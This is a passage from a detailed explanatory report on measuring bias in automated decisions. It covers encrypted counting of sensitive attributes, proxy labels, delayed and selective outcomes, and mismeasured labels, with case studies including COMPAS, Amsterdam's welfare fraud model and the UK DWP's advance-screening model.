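However, a third party that updated the result after every decision would reveal which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose the bank rejects an applicant, and group B's acceptance rate falls from 40 in 200 to 40 in 201 while group A's stays the same. The bank now knows that the applicant belongs to group B. To prevent this, the third party would have to publish results in batches, which would delay warnings, or add random noise, which would make them less precise.

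Encrypted computation removes the need to trust any single organisation with the answers. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, showed how to train a fair model, or check an existing one, while people's sensitive attributes remain encrypted. A simple version for counting works as follows:

1. Each applicant's browser represents membership of group B as 1 and membership of group A as 0.
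2. It splits this number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds. A 1 might become 37 and 64, which add up to 101.
3. The bank gets one share and the equality body gets the other. Neither share reveals anything by itself.
4. For the accepted applicants, each organisation adds up its own shares and reports only the total.
5. The two totals together, again ignoring hundreds, give the number of accepted applicants from group B.

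Suppose the bank accepts three applicants, of whom the first and third belong to group B. The bank's shares are 37, 62 and 90, which total 189, or 89 after dropping the hundreds. The equality body's shares are 64, 38 and 11, which total 113, or 13 after dropping the hundreds. Adding 89 and 13 gives 102, and dropping the hundreds again gives the count, 2. A real system would use a much larger number than 100, so that the count could never reach it.

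The method fails if the two organisations secretly combine their shares. It also can't make anyone answer, or answer truthfully. The batch problem remains because the totals reveal as much as before. Article 4a doesn't address whether a meaningless-looking share counts as sensitive data that another party has "received". A regulator that wants banks to monitor ethnic origin would probably do better to support one shared service of this kind than to leave each bank to build its own.

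### Guessing from names and addresses

A bank that cannot ask can try to infer. The best-known method, which US regulators and researchers use, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines how common a surname is in each group with where members of each group live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that 3% of group B and 1% of group A live in a certain area. For an applicant with that surname and an address in that area, the calculation gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A, so the probability of group B is 0.012/0.018, or 67%. The formula assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

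Article 9 also applies when sensitive information is inferred. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests in Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that the strict rules therefore applied. A bank that deliberately infers ethnic origin from surnames would probably need an exception too.

The inferred labels will also contain errors. Let a and b be the true acceptance rates of two equally large groups, and suppose the method mislabels a share e of each. If the mislabelled people are accepted at the same rate as the rest of their own group, the monitor will observe these rates:

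- Labelled A: (1 − e) · a + e · b
- Labelled B: (1 − e) · b + e · a

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (1 − 2e) · (a − b)

With e = 0.2, a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. With e = 0.5, the labels are no better than a coin toss and the gap disappears. Unequal group sizes shrink the measured gap further. In the lending example, 20% errors would put 200 members of group A and 160 members of group B under the label B. The 10-point gap would then look like 4, so a monitor with a tolerance of 5 points would give no warning.

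If the bank knows e, it can divide the observed gap by 1 − 2e to estimate the true gap. This also enlarges the margin of error, so at e = 0.2 the bank needs about 2.8 times as many decisions for the same precision, which is a serious problem when the smaller group already has few applicants. Uncertainty about e matters even more, because an observed gap of 6 points would mean a true gap of 7.5 points if e were 0.1 and 15 points if it were 0.3.

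Deliberate errors can protect applicants' privacy, though. In randomised response, each applicant's browser reports the wrong group with a probability of, say, 20%. The bank can't be sure of any individual's group, but it knows the error rate e exactly, and the errors are independent of its decisions. This is the easiest privacy protection to build, provided the bank has enough applicants to make up for the loss of precision.

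### When the errors are related to the decision

Inferred labels rarely have such convenient errors. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with acceptance rates of 30% and 20%, and a method that guesses each applicant's group from their address mislabels 200 people in each group. The second column below shows what happens if the better-off members of group B live in mostly group A areas and the poorer members of group A live in mostly group B areas. The third shows what happens if prosperous members of group A have moved into group B's traditional neighbourhoods and pushed out poorer members of group B.

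| | Errors unrelated to the decision | Better-off members of B live among A | Better-off members of A live among B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted among the 200 members of A labelled B | 60 | 20 | 110 |
| Accepted among the 200 members of B labelled A | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate of those labelled A | 28% | 38% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate of those labelled B | 22% | 12% | 30% |
| Observed gap | 6 points | 26 points | −10 points |

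The true gap is 10 points in every column, and the error rate is always 20%. The monitor can therefore overstate, understate or reverse the gap, and knowing the error rate is not enough to correct the result. Collecting more decisions would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

Much of the evidence on real proxies comes from the United States, where lenders must ask about race for mortgages but generally may not for other loans. Researchers can therefore use mortgage records to compare guesses with reported race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues did this in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), with location as the proxy. When they assigned people to a group only if the probability exceeded a threshold, they generally overestimated the gap between groups, and the size of the error depended strongly on the threshold. People whose address makes their group almost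 certain live in segregated areas and may differ financially from the rest of their group.

They also tried counting each person partly in each group, so that the applicant above would count as 0.67 of a member of group B and 0.33 of a member of group A. This tended to underestimate the gap. The estimate is right only if acceptance is unrelated to group among people with the same proxy information. If the bank treats two people from the same street differently because of their ethnic origin, this method partly hides the difference in treatment.

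*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) proves that proxies for group membership generally cannot determine the true gap between groups, however much data there is. It calculates the full range of gaps consistent with the data. A monitor should report this range as well as its usual margin of error, because that margin accounts only for chance variation.

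Sometimes the range is still informative. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits without knowing any taxpayer's race. They combined two estimates, one of which should be too high and the other too low, and checked the conditions for this against records that did include race. They found that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide, but even its lowest value is a large disparity. A bank with a true gap of 10 points and a tolerance of 5 is less likely to get a range that lies entirely above its tolerance.

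A proxy is also good enough when the proxy itself is the suspected cause of unequal treatment. If an employer worries that its model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, it should compare applicants by name, whether or not the names correctly reveal their ethnic origin.

### How far checking individuals avoids the problem

Biewer and colleagues' monitor, which compares each applicant with similar made-up ones, needs no group labels. It still processes personal data, and sometimes sensitive data, since a CV may mention a church or a disability. Clemont, which compares real applicants with each other, also has to store such data.

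Group data is needed again when someone chooses the fairness contract. Knowing whether postcode is a stand-in for ethnic origin helps them decide whether it should count as a relevant difference between two applicants. Census figures for whole areas, which are not personal data, may be enough to show this. But a bank that wanted to know whether its own model used a combination of variables as a stand-in would need group labels for at least a sample of real applicants.

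Interpreting the warnings also requires group data, because checking whether the monitor flags some groups more often than others is itself a group comparison, with all the difficulties above. Since the monitor can miss a disadvantage that builds up across many applicants, a bank can reasonably argue under Article 4a that individual checks are no substitute for ethnicity data. A labelled sample, renewed from time to time, would be a sensible compromise because it exposes fewer people's data than labelling every applicant and still lets the bank check its proxies.

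## Which outcomes the monitor never sees

Even a bank that knows every applicant's group may not know their outcomes. The demographic parity gap can still be measured, because it needs only decisions, and so can Biewer and colleagues' comparisons of similar applicants. But the equal opportunity gap depends on who would repay, and Cano and colleagues point out that the usual setting in machine learning assumes the bank learns this whatever it decides. Real banks learn some outcomes years late and never learn others. They may also record the wrong outcome, or lose people before the monitor has any data on them. In these cases, a monitor that works as designed can report that the system is fair while the bank treats people unfairly.

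### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank may have to wait five years to find out whether a borrower repays a five-year loan. By then it has probably replaced its model, so a warning based on repayment may concern a model the bank no longer uses. A court that uses a tool to predict reoffending has the same problem, because it must wait until the end of the period the prediction covers.

Delay also distorts the figures when bad outcomes appear sooner than good ones. A borrower can default in the third month but finish repaying only at the end of the term. In the lending example, the bank accepted 300 people from group A, of whom 240 would repay, and 40 from group B, of whom 30 would. Suppose that after a year half of the defaults have happened and nobody has finished repaying. If the monitor counts every loan not in default as good, the repayment rates are 90% and 87.5%, a difference of 2.5 points.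 If it counts only loans that have ended, both rates are zero. The final rates will be 80% and 75%, a difference of 5 points.

The monitoring language that Baumeister and colleagues use can express delays between events, so a monitor can hold each decision until its outcome arrives. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, avoid the wait by filling in each missing outcome with a probability from the model. They first adjust these probabilities to match past outcomes, then replace each one when the real outcome arrives. They measured accuracy rather than gaps between groups, but an equal opportunity gap is a difference between two such accuracy figures.

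In their simulations, short delays did little harm if they were unrelated to the outcome. The estimated share of positive cases that the model identified was within 1 point of the true share on average, whether or not missing outcomes were filled in. Filling them in mainly made the estimate steadier. Results were worse when positive outcomes took 60 steps to arrive and negative ones took 5. In one run, the model appeared to identify 86% of positive cases when the true figure was 71%. Over 200 runs of a similar simulation, such errors averaged out to almost zero, but filling in the missing outcomes made the estimate about 5 points too high because the adjustment had learned mostly from the outcomes that arrived first.

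A simpler remedy is to compare only loans of the same age, such as all loans in their twelfth month, but this leaves fewer loans in each comparison, which widens the intervals. The bank could also use an early sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months, though many people who miss one payment go on to repay in full.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted applicants

Waiting doesn't reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, because they never received one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects courts, since a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has little chance to reoffend.

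The bank can calculate that 80% of the people it accepted from group A repaid, and 75% of those from group B. It can't calculate that it accepted 60% of the people in group A who would repay, and 50% of those in group B, because it never learns that 160 of the people it rejected from group A, and 30 from group B, would have repaid. Since group B's borrowers default slightly more often, the bank might conclude that it has been too generous to group B, even though it accepts a smaller share of creditworthy people from group B than from group A.

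Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when it is calculated from accepted applicants alone, because the acceptance rate in that data is 100% for both groups. A monitor that calculated the gap this way would report perfect fairness at any bank. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested for equal opportunity gaps, they sampled from records that already contained everyone's true outcome, which a lender can't do.

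Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated lenders that used such figures to correct themselves. Each applicant had a credit score from 1 to 10, which rose by one after a repayment and fell by one after a default. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, gained 0.2 on each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default. The lenders used three algorithms designed to keep the equal opportunity gap below 5 points, but had outcomes only for accepted applicants. Their true gaps averaged between 30 and 41 points, about the same as the 38 points of a lender that ignored fairness and maximised profit.

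### Estimating what rejected applicants would have done

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. If the bank accepted one in ten, it would lend to 70 more people from group A and 16 more from group B. On average, 16 of those in group A and 3 of those in group B would repay. Each represents ten applicants the model would reject, so the bank would estimate that the model rejects 160 people in group A and 30 in group B who would repay, which are the true numbers.

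This is expensive, however, because 67 of the 86 extra loans would end in default, on top of the 70 defaults the bank already has. Some of those borrowers would be worse off than if the bank had rejected them. The estimate for group B would also be very unreliable. There is about a one in eight chance that only one of the 16 would repay. Group B's acceptance rate among repayers would then appear to be 30/(30 + 10) = 75%, and the monitor would report a 15-point advantage for group B. A bank can reduce the losses by choosing mostly people just below its cutoff, and then weighting each outcome to reflect that person's chance of selection. But it still learns nothing about applicants who have no chance of being selected.

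Random checks are more practical when a mistake costs less. Prati and de Faria used records of 284,807 card payments to simulate a system that learned whether a payment was fraudulent for every payment it approved, but for only a random 10% of those it flagged. Without correction, the share of legitimate payments that the system approved appeared about 22 percentage points higher than it was. Weighting the checked payments by ten removed almost all of this error. A card company can check a flagged payment by calling the customer, and an employer can interview a few candidates whom its model would screen out. Both checks take staff time, but neither carries the risk of a bad loan.

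Another option is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model. This costs little but can produce errors of its own. Valdrighi and colleagues show how the error in a group's estimated acceptance rate among repayers depends on the predictions:

estimated rate = true rate × (1 − r · e / q)

Here r is the share of the group that the bank rejects, e is how much the second model overestimates the repayment rate among those people, and q is the resulting estimate of the share of the whole group that would repay. Suppose the second model predicts that 10 of the 160 rejected applicants in group B would repay, but 30 actually would. Then r is 0.8, e is −0.125 and q is 0.2, so the estimated rate is 50% × 1.5 = 75%. If the predictions for group A are right, the monitor again reports a 15-point advantage for group B.

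The bank can limit this error mathematically, but only if everyone it might reject had some chance of acceptance in the past. A bank with a fixed cutoff has never met that condition. Valdrighi and colleagues' lending algorithm therefore combines predictions with extra loans to riskier applicants. In the simulation, it reduced the true gap to 3 points, and the lender finished with 1,246 units of money, compared with 1,625 for the lender that ignored fairness. Closing the gap probably accounts for much of the difference, since a comparison algorithm that had access to everyone's true outcome finished with only 1,157. A version that never accepted the least promising applicants kept the gap at 5 points and finished with 1,326, so it may be enough to lend to some people who are not far below the cutoff.

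A bank that can't take such risks can report a range. The table shows what the lending example's data imply under different assumptions about the rejected applicants, ignoring chance variation. The true shares who would repay are 23% in group A and 19% in group B.

| Assumed share of rejected applicants who would repay | Group A's acceptance rate among repayers | Group B's | Equal opportunity gap |
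|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 26% to 100% | 16% to 100% | −74 to 84 points |
| 15% to 30% | 53% to 70% | 38% to 56% | −2 to 31 points |
| 18% to 25% | 58% to 66% | 43% to 51% | 7 to 23 points |

Without assumptions the range is useless, and it shows that group B is at a disadvantage only under the narrowest assumption, which the bank would need evidence for. A follow-up study could provide some, for instance by asking a credit agency how many rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But it would cover only people who found another lender. They are probably better risks than the rest, and their loans may have had different terms. Still, reporting a range alongside its assumption is more honest than reporting a single figure from a model that nobody has been able to check.

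### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A monitor that has an outcome for everyone can still go wrong if that outcome isn't the one that matters. A well-known case comes from US health care, where hospitals use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health costs rather than illness, and because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

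The researchers compared the number of chronic illnesses and the medical test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at each level of risk. Among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that average spending on Black patients before they joined such programmes was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients.

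To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, as the research foundation NIHCM explains. This raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual group measures would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. A monitor that compared its predictions with actual costs would therefore have found little wrong. A demographic parity monitor would even have indicated that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those chosen for help. The researchers found the bias only because they also had records of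 the patients' health.

Lenders and employers can have similar problems. If a bank's staff let late payers from one group renegotiate but report those from another as defaults, its records will exaggerate the difference in how reliably the groups repay. If an employer judges its hiring model by managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings will carry over into its assessment of the model.

The remedy is to measure the outcome another way, at least for a sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels. The researchers tried it on 1,024 patients, about 3% of their data, comparing chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as labels. The tool could help select a fairer label from this sample. But somebody has to think of the alternatives and collect data on them, which is harder for a bank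 or an employer than for a hospital that already keeps medical records.

### People who never apply

In the lending example, the bank accepts 40 of group B's 200 applicants. Suppose people in group B hear that the bank rarely lends to them, and 67 of the 160 it would have rejected don't apply. The bank now accepts 40 of 133, or 30%, the same as in group A. The parity gap has disappeared even though the bank has made no additional loans to group B.

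Henzinger and colleagues describe a similar risk with voice assistants, which understand native English speakers better than other users. If dissatisfied users leave, the company collects less data on their accents, and the service may get even worse for users with similar accents who stay. A monitor that measured only average service quality for current users could show an improvement, because the worst-served users would no longer be in the data.

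An earlier filter has the same effect. A recruiter may discard some CVs before the model scores the rest, or a website may turn away anyone without a permanent address. A monitor attached to the scoring model has no record of these people. An employer should therefore start counting applicants at the first step it controls, including those who begin an application but don't finish it.

To find out who was deterred altogether, the bank has to compare its applicants with the people who could have applied. Census figures may reveal a large shortfall, but they don't show who wanted a loan or would have qualified. A survey of people who considered applying would be more informative, but it would cost more and uneven response rates could distort it. A monitor can at least report the number of applicants from each group next to the gap, so that staff would notice if group B's applications had fallen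 by a third.

### What happens after the score

Unfairness can also arise after the system has produced its scores. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues describe an algorithm that automatically selected patients with scores in the top few percent. Patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles were merely flagged, and their place in the programme depended partly on their doctor. If doctors recommended White patients more readily than equally ill Black patients, a monitor of the scores would not detect it.

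The same can happen at a bank. Suppose 100 applicants from each group score just below the cutoff, and loan officers make exceptions for 30 from group A and 10 from group B. The two groups then get loans at different rates even though their scores are equally distributed. Even if acceptance rates are equal, one group may pay more interest or get smaller loans.

The bank should therefore record the score, the final decision and the terms of the loan together. This is fairly easy if one organisation does both the scoring and the lending, but a separate credit agency and lender would have to link their records, which raises the legal difficulties of sharing personal data.

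### When decisions change the next applicants

Some of these problems reinforce themselves when the model is retrained. A bank that retrains on its own loans has outcomes only for the kinds of people it already accepts. If it wrongly rejects people with short employment histories, its later data won't correct the mistake. Accepting some applicants at random would correct it, which is another reason to pay for random acceptances.

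Decisions also change people's circumstances. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a bank that offers loans to eligible people in both groups at equal rates. If people in the disadvantaged group are more likely to default, many of them may end up with lower credit scores than before, even though the equal opportunity gap stays at zero.

They therefore built a monitor for a different quantity, the difference between the two groups' average credit scores. Since an ordinary running average lags behind a changing value, the monitor stores two numbers, or "registers", for each group. R estimates the group's average at the start, and C is the total change since then. When an applicant with credit score x_t arrives, the monitor calculates

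R_t = ((t − 1) · R_{t−1} + x_t − C_{t−1}) / t

C_t = C_{t−1} + change caused by the decision and its outcome

Subtracting C makes scores from different times comparable, as if everyone had applied on the first day. The current average is then about R_t + C_t. In a group of N people, a repaid loan raises one person's score by a point and so raises the average by 1/N. A default lowers it by 1/N, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. With a group of 10 people, the first three loans might go as follows:

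| Applicant's credit score | Outcome | R | C | Estimated current average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Repays | 5.00 | 0.1 | 5.10 |
| 7 | Repays | 5.95 | 0.2 | 6.15 |
| 6 | Defaults | 5.90 | 0.1 | 6.00 |

For the third applicant, the monitor subtracts 0.2 from 6 to get 5.8, then averages this with the earlier values of 5 and 6.9 to get 5.9. Adding the total change of 0.1 gives 6.0. The monitor also provides an interval, but it is wide. With scores from 0 to 10 and 1,000 applicants from each group, the error in the difference between the groups would be about 1.9 points at any one moment.

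Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated lending with three starting gaps and two bank policies. Its estimates matched the true difference throughout, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The policy that maximised profit was fairer in the long run than the one that equalised opportunity, as earlier simulations had found. In a second set of tests, an allocator divided attention between 5 or 10 locations, as an inspection service might, and incidents became rarer at the locations that received it. The monitor tracked how much the allocator's chance of discovering an incident differed between two locations, under three allocation policies. It again gave useful estimates at every step, and each took 28 microseconds.

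All of this depends on knowing how much each decision changes the average. The researchers knew this in the simulations because they wrote the rule themselves. A real credit score depends on a person's whole financial history, including debts to other lenders, so it doesn't move by one point per loan. It can also fall because of an illness or a lost job. The monitor also relies on the assumptions that repayment is visible immediately and that every member of a group is equally likely to apply, neither of which is true of a bank.

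Errors in the assumed effect build up over time. Suppose a loan changes a borrower's score by 0.8 points, but the monitor uses 1 point. If the group's average has risen steadily by 1.6 points, C will be 2.0. R partly offsets this because it averages over the whole period, but the final estimate is still about 0.2 points too high. The error grows with the average, while the interval gets narrower.

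The assumption could hold where an organisation's own rules determine the effect, as when a housing office awards a fixed number of points for each year of waiting. But such an office could usually calculate the average from its own records, without a statistical monitor. For lending and recruitment, the assumption will probably hold very rarely. Henzinger and colleagues list relaxing it as future work, along with handling incomplete or noisy observations.

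A bank could still use the method by running it twice, with the smallest and largest plausible effects of its loans, and reporting the range between the results. The range would widen as the assumed changes accumulated, so the bank would need to restart periodically with a fresh random sample of credit scores from each group. If it can take such samples regularly, it can compare the groups' average scores directly, without assuming anything about the effects of its loans.

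## What monitoring has found on real records

Most of the monitors described so far ran on simulations or standard research data sets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes a running total of small excesses, but tests it only on a simulated shift, with 30 made-up observations per model. Less evidence comes from records of real decisions. Some of it comes from replays, in which researchers feed old records to a monitor in date order as if it had been running at the time. A replay can show when an alarm would have come, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. Researchers also tend to replay data in which they already expect to find a problem. Evidence from systems in use is scarcer, and the most detailed comes from two welfare authorities.

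### COMPAS, replayed from 2013

Baumeister and colleagues replayed the Florida records that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They wrote their monitor in RTLola, a language for describing checks on streams of timed events. The relevant events are screenings, which include the defendant's number, group and risk score, and new offences, which include the defendant's number.

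A statistical estimate needs many independent observations, but a court's records form one long stream of events. The researchers therefore group the events by defendant number and treat each defendant as one observation. This assumes that one person's screening doesn't affect another's.

The monitor then works as follows:

1. When a defendant's screening arrives, it opens a record and starts counting days.
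2. If the defendant reoffends, it adds this to the record.
3. On day 730, it adds the defendant to the totals for their group, according to whether they reoffended and whether COMPAS had rated them high-risk (a score above 6).
4. It deletes the individual record and recalculates, for each group, the share rated high-risk among people who reoffended and among people who did not.
5. If either share differs by more than 10 percentage points between two groups, it raises an alarm.

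The two years match the period COMPAS predictions cover. The monitor waits until day 730 even for people who reoffend in the first month, which avoids the distortion that arises when bad outcomes become known sooner than good ones.

Once the first two years had passed, the monitor raised an alarm after less than a month of outcomes. The gap between the false positive rates of black and white defendants (the shares rated high-risk among those who did not reoffend) grew quickly and then stayed far above 10 percentage points. A live monitor would have raised the alarm by about February 2015, roughly a year before ProPublica published its findings in 2016.

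That is an improvement on an audit, but it would have come too late for everyone in the data, who were all screened in 2013 and 2014. Baumeister and colleagues reply that courts use such tools for many years, so the first two years matter comparatively little. A monitor that compared only how often COMPAS rated each group high-risk needs no outcomes, so it could have produced results within weeks, but it could not have shown that the tool's mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

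The researchers later repeated the test with FairMon, their tool for this kind of monitoring. Its new commands for probabilities cut the check on reoffenders from 30 lines to 13. Shorter checks are easier to get right, and Baumeister and colleagues describe the old way of writing them as error-prone even for experts. In their first paper, for example, a formula labelled as the false positive check mistakenly compares people who did reoffend.

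### False alarms and the starting guess

After only five outcomes, one unusual case can move a group's rate by 20 points. To prevent false alarms at this stage, the monitor starts with a guess and lets the data gradually outweigh it. If k of the n people counted so far were rated high-risk, the estimated rate is

(k + γκ) / (n + κ)

where γ is the guess and κ is its weight. For COMPAS, the researchers set γ to 0.5 and κ to 100, which is like starting each group with 100 imaginary people, 50 of them rated high-risk. With equal numbers in both groups, a true gap of 20 points would reach the 10-point limit only after about 100 real outcomes per group.

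Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor on a made-up company, so they knew whether its hiring was fair. In the fair version, the company hired 50% of men and 50% of women, and the monitor raised no alarms. In the unfair version, it hired 50% of men and 20% of women, and the monitor raised alarms continuously from about step 85.

The fair version was an easy test, however, because the true rate was the same as the starting guess. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 20%, and the monitor, with the COMPAS settings, has counted 1,000 people from one group and 50 from the other. It would estimate a rate of 250/1,100, or 23%, for the larger group and 60/150, or 40%, for the smaller. This 17-point gap doesn't exist and appears only because the guess has more influence on the smaller group's estimate. The same effect is unlikely to explain the COMPAS alarm, since that gap persisted as real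 outcomes outweighed the guess. But a bank with few applicants from one group should set the guess close to its usual acceptance rate or use one of the intervals with proven error bounds.

A second set of tests simulated universities that assign students to seminars by different methods, with 2,000 scenarios of 100 applicants for each method. With one choice of settings, the monitor raised 1,031 alarms on a method designed to equalise acceptance rates between men and women, or about one for every 194 applicants. With a limit of 10 points and κ at 80, a lottery set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method, but only about 6 times as many with κ at 30.

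The researchers treat a large contrast between the methods as a sign of good settings. That is debatable, because a lottery favours nobody, so most of its alarms must come from chance in small samples. The tests are more useful for showing that an organisation should run simulations with its own applicant numbers before it chooses a limit.

### Ten years of operations on US veterans

The study of surgical risk models by Davis and colleagues is also a replay. The researchers built the models from stored records, following the design of a well-known surgical risk calculator, and no hospital used them. An automatic detector of inaccurate risk estimates led to two recalibrations of the model for deaths, four of the model for pneumonia and six of the model for readmissions. None of these was a response to a gap between groups, and the researchers found the changes in fairness only when they calculated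 the gaps separately.

All three outcomes were known within 30 days of the operation, so a hospital could have run the same comparison every quarter with little delay, but the small number of women would have made it difficult. The initial test used about 34,500 operations, of which roughly 2,600 were on women. At the overall death rate of 1.1%, about 28 of those 2,600 operations would have ended in death, and the rate for women was lower than for men.

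As a result, two comparisons from the same test differ greatly in precision. Among patients who survived, the model correctly classed women as low-risk more often than men, by 12.5 points (95% interval 11.2 to 13.8). Among patients who died, it appeared to identify women as high-risk more often than men, by 8.6 points (95% interval −22.5 to 21.5). The second comparison was almost uninformative, although it matters more to a patient whose risk the model might miss.

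The researchers compared only Black and White patients by race because the other racial groups were too small, even though the full data included more than 21,000 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Few banks or employers will have as many records as this national hospital system.

### A public feed of moderation decisions

FairMon can also read decisions from systems in use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give reasons for each moderation decision, and a public database collects these reasons. Baumeister and colleagues connected FairMon to the database and examined the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025. For each language, they tracked the daily share of decisions that were automated.

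For Italian and English content, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German it varied widely and often fell below 80%, but approached 100% at weekends. The weekend pattern suggests that people who can review German content mostly work on weekdays. The researchers think some languages may have too few fluent moderators, which leads the platform to rely too much on automation.

Content moderation is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. This gap alone also does not show that anyone got worse decisions, because the comparison does not include which decisions were right. Human moderators might be more careful than the software, or slower and less consistent. The kinds of content may also differ between languages, which can make the gap misleading, just as a company-wide gap can be misleading when two departments attract different applicants. Comparing successful appeals by language would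 provide better evidence.

The case shows that outsiders can monitor a large system without its owner's help if the law makes the records public. The volume of records is manageable. Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million a day, but one of the checks needed only 380,000 of them, and selecting these before the download cut the loading time by 93%. Outsiders could not do the same with a bank's loan decisions, because the bank does not have to publish them.

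### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. It would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Much of the published detail comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

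The model used 15 pieces of information about each application, but not the applicant's sex or ethnic background. It sent every application with a risk score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Being investigated without good cause was therefore a harm in itself, and the city chose to measure the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

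This measure is easier to calculate than a bank's equal opportunity gap because the city investigated the people it flagged, so it could count the wrong flags without knowing what an investigation of everyone else would have found. But the count relied on investigators' judgement, and the city acknowledged that its definition of "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

Before the pilot, the city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model also show how much depends on the choice of measure:

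| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The difference is reversed in the last row because the groups had different shares of applications worth investigating. The figures imply about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. These shares may reflect bias, since they are based on judgements by the city's own staff.

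The city then retrained the model. Among applications worth investigating, the city gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and it did the opposite among the other applications. On the earlier data, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, got wider.

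In 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the gaps had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city ended the project in November 2023, about three months after the pilot.

The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam instead describes the analysis of bias as inconclusive, because the evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. Both accounts could be right, since a gap that is large in relative terms can still be within the margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 500 men and 500 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The difference is 22% in relative terms but only 2.2 percentage points, with a standard margin of error of 3.9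 points. Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for its comparisons, so the reversal is better treated as a warning sign than as an established bias.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the model worked. According to the project page, it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The second account fits better with the city's decision to stop. A plausible explanation for what Lighthouse Reports found is that more than half of the applications in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas the manual process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

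The city also lost its point of comparison when the model completely replaced the manual process. Caseworkers, like the model, had wrongly investigated women more often than men, so the pilot's gap between the sexes may not have been worse than before. The city could have checked this by sending a random share of applications through the old process.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

The longest-running live case is in the United Kingdom. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk and sends the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or refuses them. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* dates the model's start to 2021–22 and mentions a weekly fairness analysis.

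An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in which people the model referred and in what employees then decided. The public learned of this only because the charity Public Law Project obtained the document under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

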